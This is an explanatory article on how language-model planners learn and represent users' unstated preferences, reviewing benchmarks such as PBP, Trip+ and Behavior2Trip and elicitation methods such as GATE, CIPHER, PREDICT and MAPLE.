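# Learned Representations of User Preferences for Language Model Planning

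## What an acceptable plan is and how preferences can be represented

A learned representation of user preferences is a stored record of what one person tends to want, which a language model can consult when it makes plans for that person. The record is useful because even a simple request can leave a preference unstated. Suppose someone asks a kitchen assistant, "Get me something to drink with my sandwich," and the kitchen has iced green tea, water and coffee. Any of these would meet the request, but this person likes cold drinks with some flavour and did not think to say so. If the assistant brings coffee, it will have to go back for another drink.

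The request comes from Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, who use it to introduce CLIPR, a method for learning preferences through conversation. Their set-up starts with a request $x$ and a set of candidate actions $A(x)$, which here might hold the drinks and a bag of crisps. The correct actions $C(x)$ are the candidates that satisfy everything the request states, so the crisps drop out. The preferred action $a^*$ is the member of $C(x)$ that also fits what the user wants and has not stated, in this case the iced tea:

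$$a^* \in C(x) \subseteq A(x)$$

A latent preference is an unstated want that determines which of several correct actions suits the user. Hyk and Saisubramanian use the term "preference dimension" for an attribute that affects the choice, such as temperature or sweetness. Knowing this user's temperature preference rules out the coffee, but choosing between the tea and the water also requires knowing their flavour preference.

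A uniform random guess over $C(x)$ would find $a^*$ one time in three, but language models do not guess uniformly. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Inferring the Unspoken* that models make such choices using generic defaults rather than evidence about the user. This probably suits people with common tastes, but it will fail everyone else in the same way each time.

### From one action to a long plan

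A planner is a language model that chooses an action or a sequence of actions to meet a request, which can be as simple as fetching a drink. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) defines the general planning problem as a starting state, a set of goal states and a function $T$ that gives the state each action leads to. A plan is a sequence of actions $(a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$ that leads from the starting state $s_0$ to a goal state $s_n$, where $s_{i+1} = T(s_i, a_i)$ at each step. In trip planning, the actions are bookings and visits. A household robot's actions are movements such as opening the fridge.

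Some planners write the whole sequence of actions at once from the starting state, which Cao and colleagues call open-loop planning. In closed-loop planning, the model chooses each action based on the results of the earlier ones. Either kind may first break a large task into subtasks and then choose actions for each.

The notation for the drinks still works if each candidate in $A(x)$ is a complete plan, but $C(x)$ grows. A plan with five open choices and three correct options at each has $3^5 = 243$ correct versions, and the user may care about any of the five choices. They may also care about properties of the plan that no single action has. Xu and colleagues include household preferences over one action (whether to wash an apple or cut it), over a whole category of objects (which foods go where in the fridge) and over the order of tasks.

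### Why a request never states everything

Instructions are incomplete partly because speakers leave out what they expect the listener to fill in, a point Xu and colleagues take from the philosopher Paul Grice and the linguist George Zipf. For example, "Clean the kitchen" doesn't specify where things belong, what needs washing by hand or which job comes first.

People expect the same of language models. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". In the notation above, $C(x)$ has more than one member. In their example, a developer writes standing instructions for a travel adviser and never mentions visas. This omission is easy to miss because the requirement applies only to international trips, and developers tend to add an instruction after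 they see something go wrong.

Users omit other details because they do not yet know them. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a report. Between their first and final queries, the junior researchers mostly added scope (a period, a place, a population), technical terms, and preferences about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. A user who does not yet know a technical term cannot include it in the first request, however careful they are.

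The set-up has more difficulty with a user who has not yet formed the preference. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, describe a traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would gladly accept a lower rating at less than half the price. The traveller cannot say in advance how much lower, because that depends on which restaurants are available. The plan they would like best may break a condition they stated, in which case it lies outside $C(x)$ and the assumption that $a^* \in C(x)$ fails.

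Zhang and colleagues deal with this by splitting the request. They treat the destination, dates and group size as fixed, and conditions like the rating as preferences that the user phrased as rules. The exception is one deal-breaker, which no other advantage can offset. They also replace the single $a^*$ with a set of acceptable plans. A plan is acceptable if it respects the fixed part and the deal-breaker, and if its value to the user is at most a small tolerance below that of the best plan the literal request allows.

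A single favourite is a fair description of a user's preferences when choosing among a handful of drinks, but a set of acceptable plans is more realistic for a week's travel, where many itineraries are nearly alike. A single favourite is easier to score, and it does little harm as long as everything the user stated is a firm requirement.

### Correct, preferred and helpful plans

Researchers may mean different things when they call a plan acceptable. A correct plan meets everything the request states. Checking this requires the request and some facts about the world, but no knowledge of the user. The coffee example passes this check.

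A preferred plan is a correct plan that also fits the user's latent preferences. The two usual ways to check this are to compare the plan with a written profile of the user or to show the user several plans and record which one they pick. The two methods can give different results because people do not always choose in line with what they have said about themselves.

A plan is helpful if it lets the person using it reach the goal accurately and quickly. This definition follows *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), which describes an interface where people use written plans to answer multi-step maths and trivia questions. To measure preference, the researchers showed participants two plans for a question and asked which they expected to help more. To measure helpfulness, they then gave participants one of the two plans at random, one step at a time, and recorded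 whether their first answer was right and how many seconds they took.

The difference hardly matters for a drink, which the person only has to consume, but it matters when the person must carry out the plan. A traveller comparing two itineraries may pick the fuller one, then spend most of the day running between museums and see little in any of them. The itinerary was correct, since every museum was open and every ticket was valid, and the traveller had preferred it. But a choice made beforehand is a prediction of how well the plan will suit the person, and that prediction can be wrong. Readers therefore need to know which of these standards a test applied before they can interpret a planner's success rate.

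### Four forms of preference representation

A planner can take account of a user's preferences only if it receives them in some form. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the behaviour of an ordinary agent as $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t)$, the probability of each action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the state of the environment $s_t$ and the agent's internal record $h_t$. A personalised agent, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, p_u)$, has one more input, the preference representation $p_u$, which holds what the system has learned about user $u$. The table lists the main forms of $p_u$; "weights" are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

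| Form | What it stores | Who can read it | What must be rerun for a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference rules | A short numbered list of instructions in plain language | Anyone, including the user | Elicitation (asking the user questions) and the writing of the list |
| Preference summary | A passage of text about the user, written by a model | Anyone, including the user | The summary-writing model, over the new user's history |
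| User vector | A short list of numbers that steers a model | No person; only a model trained to use it | Usually a trained encoder, over a few of the user's past exchanges |
| Adapter weights | A small set of weights added to a model's own | No person; only the model they were trained for | Usually a training run on the user's data |

Rules are the easiest representation to picture. In Hyk and Saisubramanian's user study, one conversation produced "Always serve drinks cold" and "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch; morning is fine". Under those rules, iced green tea can be served with a sandwich at eleven in the morning. At three in the afternoon, $a^*$ becomes water, because green tea contains caffeine. The user can read both rules and delete one that is wrong.

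A preference summary is a looser description that a model writes from a record of what the user has chosen or rejected. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the model writes each new summary from the previous one and the interactions since, so it never has to reread the full history. Text can also have more structure than a passage or a list. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) represents each user as typed blocks for different contexts, and these blocks may conflict with one another.

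The numerical forms need a little more explanation. A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. An adapter leaves these fixed and adds a correction. In the common low-rank form called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the correction to an original matrix $W_0$ is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

Here $A$ is a matrix, not the candidate set $A(x)$. Suppose $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, the adapter needs only 65,536 numbers. The most direct way to personalise a model is to train one adapter per user. *Aplaud* (2026) describes one such method, OPPU, which adds each user's adapter on top of a shared one trained on everyone's data.

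A user vector is far smaller. In many systems, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) explains, users with similar preferences have vectors that lie close together. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, show how such a vector can steer a model through LoRA. They keep $A$ and $B$ the same for all users and place the user's vector $z_u$ between them:

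$$\Delta W_u = B \,\mathrm{diag}(z_u)\, A$$

In the example above, $z_u$ would have eight numbers, each of which scales one shared direction of change up or down. An encoder, a network that converts examples into numbers, computes $z_u$ from a few of the user's past exchanges, so a new user needs no training run.

The alternative to all of these is to put the user's whole history in the prompt, the text a model receives with each request. This preserves every detail and avoids storing a mistaken rule that could mislead the planner for months. But as Hyk and Saisubramanian point out, the model then has to infer the preferences again from raw interactions on every request. Liu and colleagues add that long histories are slow and expensive to process, and that language models have difficulty extracting preferences from noisy ones. The user also has no statement of the system's conclusions to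 check or correct.

### Terms from training and testing

Much of the evidence about preferences comes from pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. A reward model learns from many such picks to give any output a score $r$ that predicts how people would choose. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

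Equal scores give even odds, and a one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 4 has no meaning on its own.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to change a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. The standard reward model pools comparisons from many people, so a planner trained this way can still get an individual user's preferences wrong, for example by bringing coffee to someone who wanted iced tea.

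To test personalisation without recruiting people, researchers often use a simulated user, a language model that plays a person with a fixed, written set of preferences. Hyk and Saisubramanian instruct theirs to treat its profile as complete and to express indifference when the profile doesn't cover a question. In Zhang and colleagues' version, a hidden numerical profile determines whether the user accepts a plan, and a language model without access to the profile only puts the decision into words. Simulated users can converse with a system and rate it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) cautions that success with a simulated user shows only that the system can handle the simulator.

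An LLM judge is a large language model that scores the output of another model, usually against written criteria. For plans, the criteria can be the user's preferences. The judge in *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a planning benchmark, receives a numbered list of preferences and must name each one the plan violates. A single violation fails the whole plan. Balepur and colleagues have their judge compare two plans. They run it twice, reversing the order of the plans the second time, and record a tie unless it picks the same plan both times.

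### Kinds of transfer

Transfer is the use of a preference representation somewhere other than where the system learned it. A rule about cold drinks transfers to a new scene if it still works in a different kitchen, with other bottles in the fridge. It transfers to a new task if the planner can use it to pack a picnic as well as to answer a single request. Transfer to a new domain goes further. Liu and colleagues give the example of a music service using what a film service has learned about someone's tastes, which at present stays within one application.

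In transfer to a new model, one language model learns the preferences and another plans with them. Rules and summaries can at least be tried with the new model, because any language model can read text. A user vector or an adapter depends on the internal structure of the model it was trained with, so a different model cannot use it without further training.

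## Finding out why a planner's solutions are rejected

A person may reject a correct plan because the planner had not learned their preference (an acquisition error), or because it had learned the preference but failed to plan accordingly (a planning error). Either error could make a kitchen robot leave strawberries on the counter of someone who keeps fruit in the fridge, so the result alone does not show which one occurred. Correcting an acquisition error requires better evidence about the user, which would not help with a planning error.

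A simple way to separate preference errors from planning errors is to give the planner the true preference and have it plan again. Any error that remains is a planning error.

### The Preference-based Planning benchmark

Xu and colleagues built the Preference-based Planning benchmark (PBP) around this comparison. It contains 290 preferences for a simulated household: 75 about single actions, 135 about categories of objects (usually where to put them) and 80 about the order of subtasks. The main experiments use only the 215 placement and ordering preferences.

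In each test case, the model receives three demonstrations of the user's past behaviour and a new request in a new scene. The demonstrations have no labels, and each may show several habits, so the model has to infer which habit matters for the request. Some models receive the demonstrations as video from the user's point of view. Others receive a text description of the scene and a log of the actions, so they don't have to recognise objects on screen.

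In one case, the user likes to put fruit on the bed. Across the three demonstrations, an orange, an apple, a banana and a strawberry go on the bed, a pen and a DVD go on a table, and a textbook goes on a shelf. The new scene has a grape, a pencil and a banana. GPT-4.1 moved the two pieces of fruit to the bed and left the pencil where it was. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, put all three objects on the bed.

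Xu and colleagues measure error by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's list of actions into the reference plan. The reference plans average 15.80 actions for placement preferences and 35.87 for ordering preferences.

Edit distance is a crude measure of how well a plan suits someone. Suppose the reference plan for the fruit case also takes the pencil to the table, which the researchers say would have been ideal. Llama's plan then has two wrong actions (carrying the pencil to the bed and placing it there), so its distance is 2. GPT-4.1's plan lacks all four pencil actions, so its distance is 4, although most people would probably prefer it. This matters less in averages over thousands of cases, but a small difference in edit distance is weak evidence about which plan a user would choose.

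### Splitting the error

The experiment compares three conditions:

- The model plans directly from the demonstrations, with a prompt that does not mention preferences.
- The model first writes down the preference it infers from the demonstrations, then plans from that statement. Xu and colleagues call this two-stage method InTU, for "Inferring the Unspoken".
- The model plans with the same second-stage prompt, but the researchers fill in the true preference.

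For GPT-5.5, the overall errors are 14.00, 7.45 and 4.96. The true preference therefore removes 9.04 points of error, and the inferred one removes 6.55 of those:

$$\frac{E_{\text{direct}} - E_{\text{stated}}}{E_{\text{direct}} - E_{\text{true}}} = \frac{14.00 - 7.45}{14.00 - 4.96} = \frac{6.55}{9.04} \approx 0.72$$

So stating the preference removes about 72% of the recoverable error. A further 2.49 points of error come from inferring the wrong preference, and the remaining 4.96 come from planning. The table gives the same calculation for the other models.

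| Model | Demonstrations | Direct | Preference stated first | True preference given | Recoverable error removed by stating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Text | 14.00 | 7.45 | 4.96 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | Text | 14.63 | 7.21 | 5.18 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Text | 14.10 | 8.20 | 4.67 | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | Text | 23.26 | 17.56 | 13.62 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Video | 16.62 | 8.43 | 5.20 | 72% |
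| LLaVA-NeXT | Video | 25.35 | 21.24 | 11.10 | 29% |
| EILEV | Video | 22.99 | 22.96 | 18.88 | 1% |

The differences among the strongest models are smaller than the variation between runs, so their ranking means little. EILEV, a small video model, is clearly weaker. It identifies the right preference in only 36% of cases, and its plans barely improve even when it is given the true preference, which suggests that a written preference helps only if the planner can follow it.

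The overall figures also average two very different results. With placement preferences, GPT-5.5's error falls from 6.07 to 2.41 when it states the preference and to 0.14 when it is given the true one. With ordering preferences, the error falls from 21.92 to 12.48 when it states the preference and to 9.77 when it is given the true one, which still leaves almost ten edits in a plan of about 36 actions. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model fails largely because it doesn't acquire the preference, but this explains only a little over half of the ordering error, compared with nearly all of the placement error.

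### Knowing a preference and using it

GPT-5.5 gains 6.55 points by stating the preference, and Xu and colleagues count these points as acquisition error. The error could equally be a failure to use information the model already had, since the demonstrations were in the prompt and GPT-5.5 can usually name the preference when asked.

An additional test supports this second reading. When the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer the preference silently and output only the plan, its error fell from 16.62 to 10.14, compared with 8.19 in the same test when it wrote the preference down. So more than three-quarters of the gain came from prompting the model to consider preferences at all. Writing the preference down reduced the error somewhat further, mainly in ordering.

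The 72% would probably also be lower in a real home. The first-stage prompt in InTU lists every possible preference for the model to choose one from, while the prompt for direct planning has no such list. A deployed system would have to come up with the preference on its own.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested separately whether systems knew a user's preference and whether they acted on it, using the same 1,000 preferences for both tests. For example, if earlier chats revealed a pollen allergy, they asked the system in one session whether the user had seasonal allergies, and in another to suggest a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. When users had stated their preferences outright, GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of them but acted on only 37.9% of those it recalled. The best of the 16 systems acted on at most about two-thirds.

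This scoring may be a little harsh. An answer passed only if a judge model rated it as reflecting the preference better than an answer written without any memory of the user, so a system could fail when the generic answer already suited the user. Even so, the gap is too large to assume that a planner that can state a preference will also use it.

*From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in an agent that can recall a user's wisdom tooth extraction but still orders them a spicy dinner. Song, Li and colleagues built an agent that searches the user's history for relevant evidence and turns it into explicit guidance before acting. This raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on their tasks from 66.9 to 78.8. Part of the gain may come from better search, but the result is consistent with InTU's benefit extending beyond a simulated household.

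### Separating inference from good guesses

A model can name a preference correctly without learning anything about the user, because many people want the same things. To measure this, Xu and colleagues removed the demonstrations and asked the models to name the preference from the request and scene alone. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 85.25% to 50.36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 57.69% to 23.10%.

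Most of GPT-5.5's loss was on ordering preferences, where accuracy fell from 78.01% to 18.71%. On placement preferences, it fell only from 92.48% to 82.01%. Someone who tested only placement, with demonstrations, might conclude from the 92% score that the model had learned the user's habits, although common sense and a list of options would have produced most of that score. The other ten points presumably matter most to people with unusual habits, such as the user who keeps fruit on the bed.

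More demonstrations generally helped, with diminishing returns as the number rose from one to five. EILEV sometimes did worse with five, perhaps because the extra video was mostly noise to it.

The accuracies above come from cases where the demonstrations and the new request take place in different scenes. The researchers also tested cases in the same room with the same objects. Changing the scene lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy slightly on placement (95.01% to 92.48%) and more on ordering (86.90% to 78.01%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from video, dropped much more on ordering, from 68.21% to 52.10%. The video models also tended to succeed on different cases in the two settings, which suggests that they had partly learned features of the room rather than the user's habit.

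This comparison suggests that a habit is harder to recognise from video when the room changes. Xu and colleagues take it as evidence that preferences carry over to a new scene better once they are in words. It does not quite show that, because every model had to name the preference in words, and the models differed in whether they read text logs or watched video.

### When the planner knows the profile

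PBP tests one preference at a time. A planner for a week-long trip has to respect many preferences together, and some, such as a relaxed pace, apply to the whole plan. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 153 travel-planning conversations, using data on 40 Chinese cities. The planner can read a profile of the traveller, including their budget, interests and preferred pace, so most of its failures to suit the traveller are planning errors.

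Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the best plans overall. It scored 0.88 out of 1 for feasibility and 0.90 for meeting stated requirements, but only 0.64 for fitting the preferences in the profile. Comfort and pace were its weakest area, at 0.39. Pace problems, such as crowded days or tight connections, appeared in 99% of its plans, and 97% had problems with fatigue.

An example itinerary published by Chen and colleagues shows how a plan can satisfy a budget and still be unappealing. In it, a couple who love nature spend four days in Shenzhen. The plan includes both sights they asked for and costs less than their limit, but on the second day they spend 148 minutes in taxis to visit a coastal boardwalk for 106 minutes. They eat four of their six meals at the same duck porridge shop, and on the last day they wait at the airport for nearly six hours.

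To score fatigue, a program first turns the itinerary into a timeline with facts about each activity, such as its length and whether it involves a long transfer. A language model then plays the traveller and rates the trip from 1 to 5 on up to five dimensions. Fatigue belongs under physical comfort, where 5 means easy movement with ample rest, 3 means acceptable but visibly tiring, and 1 means a severe burden. The average rating $\bar{s}$ becomes a score between 0 and 1:

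$$S = \frac{\bar{s} - 1}{4}$$

Four different models judge every plan, and the final score is the median of theirs.

The best score, 0.5184 for GPT-5.4, corresponds to an average rating of 3.07. The worst of the 18 models scored 0.4755, or 2.90. These ratings describe mediocre trips, so Chen and colleagues' word "exhausting" seems too strong for the typical plan. The range is also very narrow. Perhaps all the models plan about equally badly, or perhaps the judges give nearly everything a 3. Running the simulator on itineraries by experienced travel agents would help settle this.

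The judges agree moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.652 between their rankings of the models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. People checked the ratings for 1,825 activities and found 93.0% consistent with the itinerary, the profile and the scoring guide. But these results show only that the judges apply the guide sensibly. Nobody took the trips, and the judges could agree with one another while making the same mistakes about what tires people.

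The finding about pace is more secure than the fatigue scores because a simpler measure also supports it. That measure, the 0.39 score for comfort and pace, comes from fixed rules, not a language model judge. For a traveller who wants a relaxed trip, one rule gives full marks if no day has more than three attractions and none if any day has five. The planner is not given these limits, and the researchers chose them without calibrating them on real travellers. Some of the apparent planning error may therefore come from differing definitions of "relaxed".

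### Where long plans lose preferences

A planner can also respect a preference at first and violate it later. *PDEU-Bench* (Lai, Song et al., 2026) scored 15 models separately on making a plan, carrying it out with software tools and revising it after each result. The users' preferences were implicit in past conversations. On average, the models respected all the relevant preferences in 51.51% of first plans and in 77.52% of tasks when calling tools, but in only 18.80% when revising.

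A single bad revision fails the task, so a model that handled each revision correctly 80% of the time would pass a task with seven revisions only 21% of the time. But Lai and colleagues apply the same all-or-nothing standard to tool calls, and a revision follows every call, so strictness alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Preferences often seem to get lost when a model rewrites a plan. Chen and colleagues saw something similar when travellers kept changing their needs. By the fourth turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for preserving earlier requirements had fallen to 0.71.

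### Inferring travel preferences from behaviour

Most travellers have no written profile, but a booking site has a record of what they clicked, saved and booked. *Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) contains 11,400 planning tasks with an average of 39.8 such actions each. A language model wrote the histories, using preferences and patterns drawn from real logs. Unlike in real histories, irrelevant places appear only among the clicks, so everything the user saved or booked fits their preferences.

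Each plan must pass commonsense checks, such as opening hours and regular meals, as well as checks against the user's preferences. On the hardest tasks, only 0.5% of GPT-4.1's plans passed everything. Cheng and colleagues identify preferences as the main bottleneck as tasks get harder, but only 3.1% of these plans passed all the commonsense checks. Unless those improved too, perfect knowledge of the user could raise the pass rate to 3.1% at most. On the easiest tasks, 17.7% of plans met the preferences and 2.2% met the commonsense checks, so common sense was clearly the tighter limit. (The medium-difficulty results are unreliable for this purpose, since GPT-4.1's reported rate for passing everything is higher than its rate for passing the commonsense checks.)

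No condition gave the planner the true preferences, so the results cannot show whether the preference failures happened because GPT-4.1 inferred the wrong preferences from the history or because it inferred the right ones and planned badly.

Some of the commonsense rules are also questionable as common sense. One forbids idle gaps of more than two hours between 9:00 and 21:00. In *Trip+*, a traveller who wants a relaxed pace is better off with a shorter day and time to rest, so a plan could lose marks under this rule for rest time that earns marks in *Trip+*.

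Cheng and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a planner, B2T-Agent, rewarding it for passing both kinds of check. On the hardest tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate example plans met all the preferences 0.3% of the time. With B2T-Agent's training, the same model met them all 5.0% of the time, while its commonsense pass rate rose only from 5.0% to 6.1%. These results make sense if imitation mostly teaches rules that are the same for everyone.

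The histories did contain useful information. When the researchers withheld them from the 8-billion-parameter version of B2T-Agent and let it ask a simulated user for feedback instead, it needed about two rounds of clarification on easy tasks and five on hard ones to match its performance with the histories.

A planner cannot infer a preference from a history that does not contain it. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, tasks had on average 0.89 requirements that the agent could learn only by asking, but the agents asked just 0.08 to 0.35 questions per task. Claude Opus 5, the best of them, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got only 69.4% of the user-dependent decisions right.

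### Diagnosing a rejected plan

These experiments suggest a procedure that needs only the planner, the user's records and a few minutes of the user's time.

1. Check the plan against the request. If it breaks a stated condition, fix that before looking for latent preferences.
2. Ask the person what was wrong, and write the answer as a specific instruction. "No more than three sights a day" is better than "relaxed", because the planner may have a different idea of relaxed. If the person's preferences conflict, the planner will also need to know which matters more. Bear in mind that a plan people like does not always help them.
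3. Add the instruction to the prompt and run the planner several times, since its output varies. If most of the new plans still fail, this is a planning error and more evidence about the user will not fix it. For order or pace, a program that checks the sequence or counts the sights may help.
4. If the new plans succeed, remove the instruction and ask the model to state the user's preference from the records before it plans. If it gets the preference right and the plan improves, keep this step.
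5. If it gets the preference wrong, have a person read the same records. If they can find the preference, the model's inference is at fault. If they cannot, the system needs to collect other evidence or ask the user.
6. Over a larger set of cases, repeat the naming test without the records. If accuracy hardly changes, the model is guessing what most people want.

If the planner revises its plan as it goes along, the check against the instruction from step 2 should cover the first version and every revision. If the first version respects the preference and a later one does not, the planner needs to be given the preference again each time it revises.

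## Choosing what evidence of preference to collect

A user's records may already show a preference. For example, someone who likes flavoured cold drinks might have taken iced tea from the fridge every day last week. If the records do not show the preference, the system must get new evidence. The user might reveal it by answering a question, sending back a coffee, making their own drink or choosing between two drinks the assistant offers. Some of these take the user much more effort than others.

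| Evidence | What it costs the user | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Attention before there is a plan to look at | Anything the system does not ask about or the user cannot put into words |
| Edits and corrections | Reading a draft and repairing it | The reason for each change, and faults the user puts up with |
| Demonstrations | Doing the task themselves | Which details were deliberate |
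| Rankings | Comparing whole plans | Which difference decided the choice |
| Past behaviour | Nothing extra | What the user would have chosen from other options |

Past behaviour, such as the booking histories in Cheng and colleagues' travel tests, is the obvious evidence to start with because it takes no extra effort to collect. But past choices may reflect what was available rather than what the user prefers, as when someone drinks iced tea all week because there is nothing else in the fridge.

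### Interviewing the user

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced GATE (generative active task elicitation), an early method for asking users questions about their preferences. One language model interviews the user, and another predicts the user's choices from the full transcript. The experiments used GPT-4 for both roles. The interviewer asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases for the user to judge.

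The researchers gave 388 participants five minutes with GATE or an alternative, such as writing a paragraph about their preferences. The topics were which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread and which email addresses a website should accept. The participants and the model then separately judged new cases. The model predicted people's answers better with GATE than with their written paragraphs in six of ten settings, or seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on all three topics, though the difference was not statistically significant for the stolen bread. Participants generally found the GATE interviews less demanding than writing. The evidence is encouraging but modest, since there were only 20 to 30 people per method and topic.

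Keeping the transcript of the conversation preserves the qualifications users attach to their preferences. For example, one participant tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked to read political articles, and a rule such as "no politics" would omit that exception. Later methods such as Hyk and Saisubramanian's CLIPR turn the conversation into short rules, which are easier for the user to check.

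### Learning from edits and demonstrations

People who use a writing assistant often correct its drafts anyway, so their edits are nearly free evidence. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced a method called CIPHER that learns from them in four steps:

1. CIPHER finds the past documents most similar to the new one and merges the preferences it stored with them into one description.
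2. The model writes a draft with this description in its prompt.
3. The user edits the draft. If the changes are large enough, the model writes a preference that would explain them. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it just used.
4. CIPHER stores the preference together with a numerical representation of the document.

The search for similar documents matters because people want different things in different contexts. The user in these experiments, simulated by GPT-4, wanted bullet points for encyclopedia articles and emojis for paper abstracts. When a simpler method learned one preference for all summaries, the user had to edit more than with no learning.

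Over 200 documents, the best version of CIPHER cut total editing by 32% for summaries and 73% for emails. Some editing remained even when the model was given the true preference. CIPHER removed about 37% of the editing that giving the model this preference would have avoided for summaries, and about 78% for emails. Three people also edited a sample of summaries and made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's as to those written with the true preference. The researchers assigned them a preference to follow, so this does not test whether CIPHER can learn what real users want.

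An edit is ambiguous evidence of a user's preferences. A user who deletes a joke may dislike humour in reports, or may just have found that joke weak. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) points out that edit distance is also a noisy measure of success, because two drafts written from the same preference can need very different amounts of editing.

Their own method, PREDICT, learns from demonstrations. The user does the task, the model attempts it using what it has learned so far, and the model revises its list of preferences to explain the differences. It can try again up to three times. PREDICT also splits compound preferences into parts, so that a mistake in one part does not affect the others, and checks each part against several of the user's examples. A language model rates how well each example supports the part, from −2 (strongly contradicts it) to +2 (strongly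 confirms it), and PREDICT drops any part that averages below 0.25. PREDICT improved on CIPHER by 41% in writing tasks, again with a simulated user.

Demonstrations can also be ambiguous, because people sometimes pick things for convenience rather than preference. In a second test, simulated users collected objects they liked from a grid, but they also picked up objects they were indifferent to if these lay on the shortest path. Similarly, someone may take water from the fridge only because it was at the front.

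### Choosing the next question

When the evidence fits several explanations, a system can keep all of them and give each a probability. Suppose the kitchen assistant knows that its user wants a cold drink but not whether they want flavour (the iced tea) or something plain (the water). It starts with a probability of 0.5 for each and asks, "Do you usually drink water with lunch?" The user says no. Suppose people who want flavour would say no 90% of the time, and people who want something plain 30% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of flavour:

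$$P(\text{flavour} \mid \text{no}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

The probability of plain falls to 0.25. If the assistant brings the tea now, it will be right 75% of the time. It could also ask one more question first:

| Next question | Chance of "yes" if the user wants flavour | Chance of "yes" if they want plain | Chance of the right drink afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
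| "Would you like it cold?" | 95% | 95% | 75% |
| "Would you like it in a glass?" | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| "Would you like something with flavour?" | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Only the third question is useful, because it is the only one the two kinds of user would answer differently. The answer about the glass is the hardest to predict, but it gives no information about the drink.

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, apply this approach to planning routes. They describe a user's preferences as a set of weights $\omega$ on features such as safety, speed and scenery. A language model reads the user's instructions $F_l$ and proposes likely weights. MAPLE then shows the user pairs of routes, and their rankings $F_h$ change the probability of each set of weights:

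$$P(\omega \mid F_h, F_l) \propto P(F_h \mid \omega)\, P(\omega \mid F_l)$$

The first term on the right comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which reward models also use to relate scores to choices. After five rankings, MAPLE with GPT-4o predicted a simulated user's choices between new routes with 88% accuracy, compared with 79% for a method that used only rankings. The instructions alone were almost enough to determine the features' relative importance.

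MAPLE is meant to ask about the pair of routes that will reduce its uncertainty most. But the formula Mahmud and colleagues give assigns a high score to a pair when each plausible set of weights makes either choice about equally likely. This would favour the question about the glass. It may also explain why the simulated user could rank only 43% of the pairs MAPLE chose, compared with about 64% of random pairs. The figure rose to 58% when a language model screened out pairs that looked too difficult.

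### Goals that change during a conversation

A fixed list of features is limiting when nobody knows in advance what the user will care about. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) used language models to add and remove possible goals during a conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea in a system called GOOD. In its example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows it to "vanilla cake for 12" and adds "no dairy" when the agent asks a question.

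After each round of conversation, GOOD proposes new sets of goals and removes unlikely ones. In one version, a language model then compares the remaining sets two at a time and picks the more likely one given the conversation. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. With $\alpha$ win points and $\beta$ loss points, a set's estimated win rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, so six win points and two loss points give 0.75. This rate shows only how often the model picked the set over the other sets GOOD had proposed, not the probability that the user has those goals.

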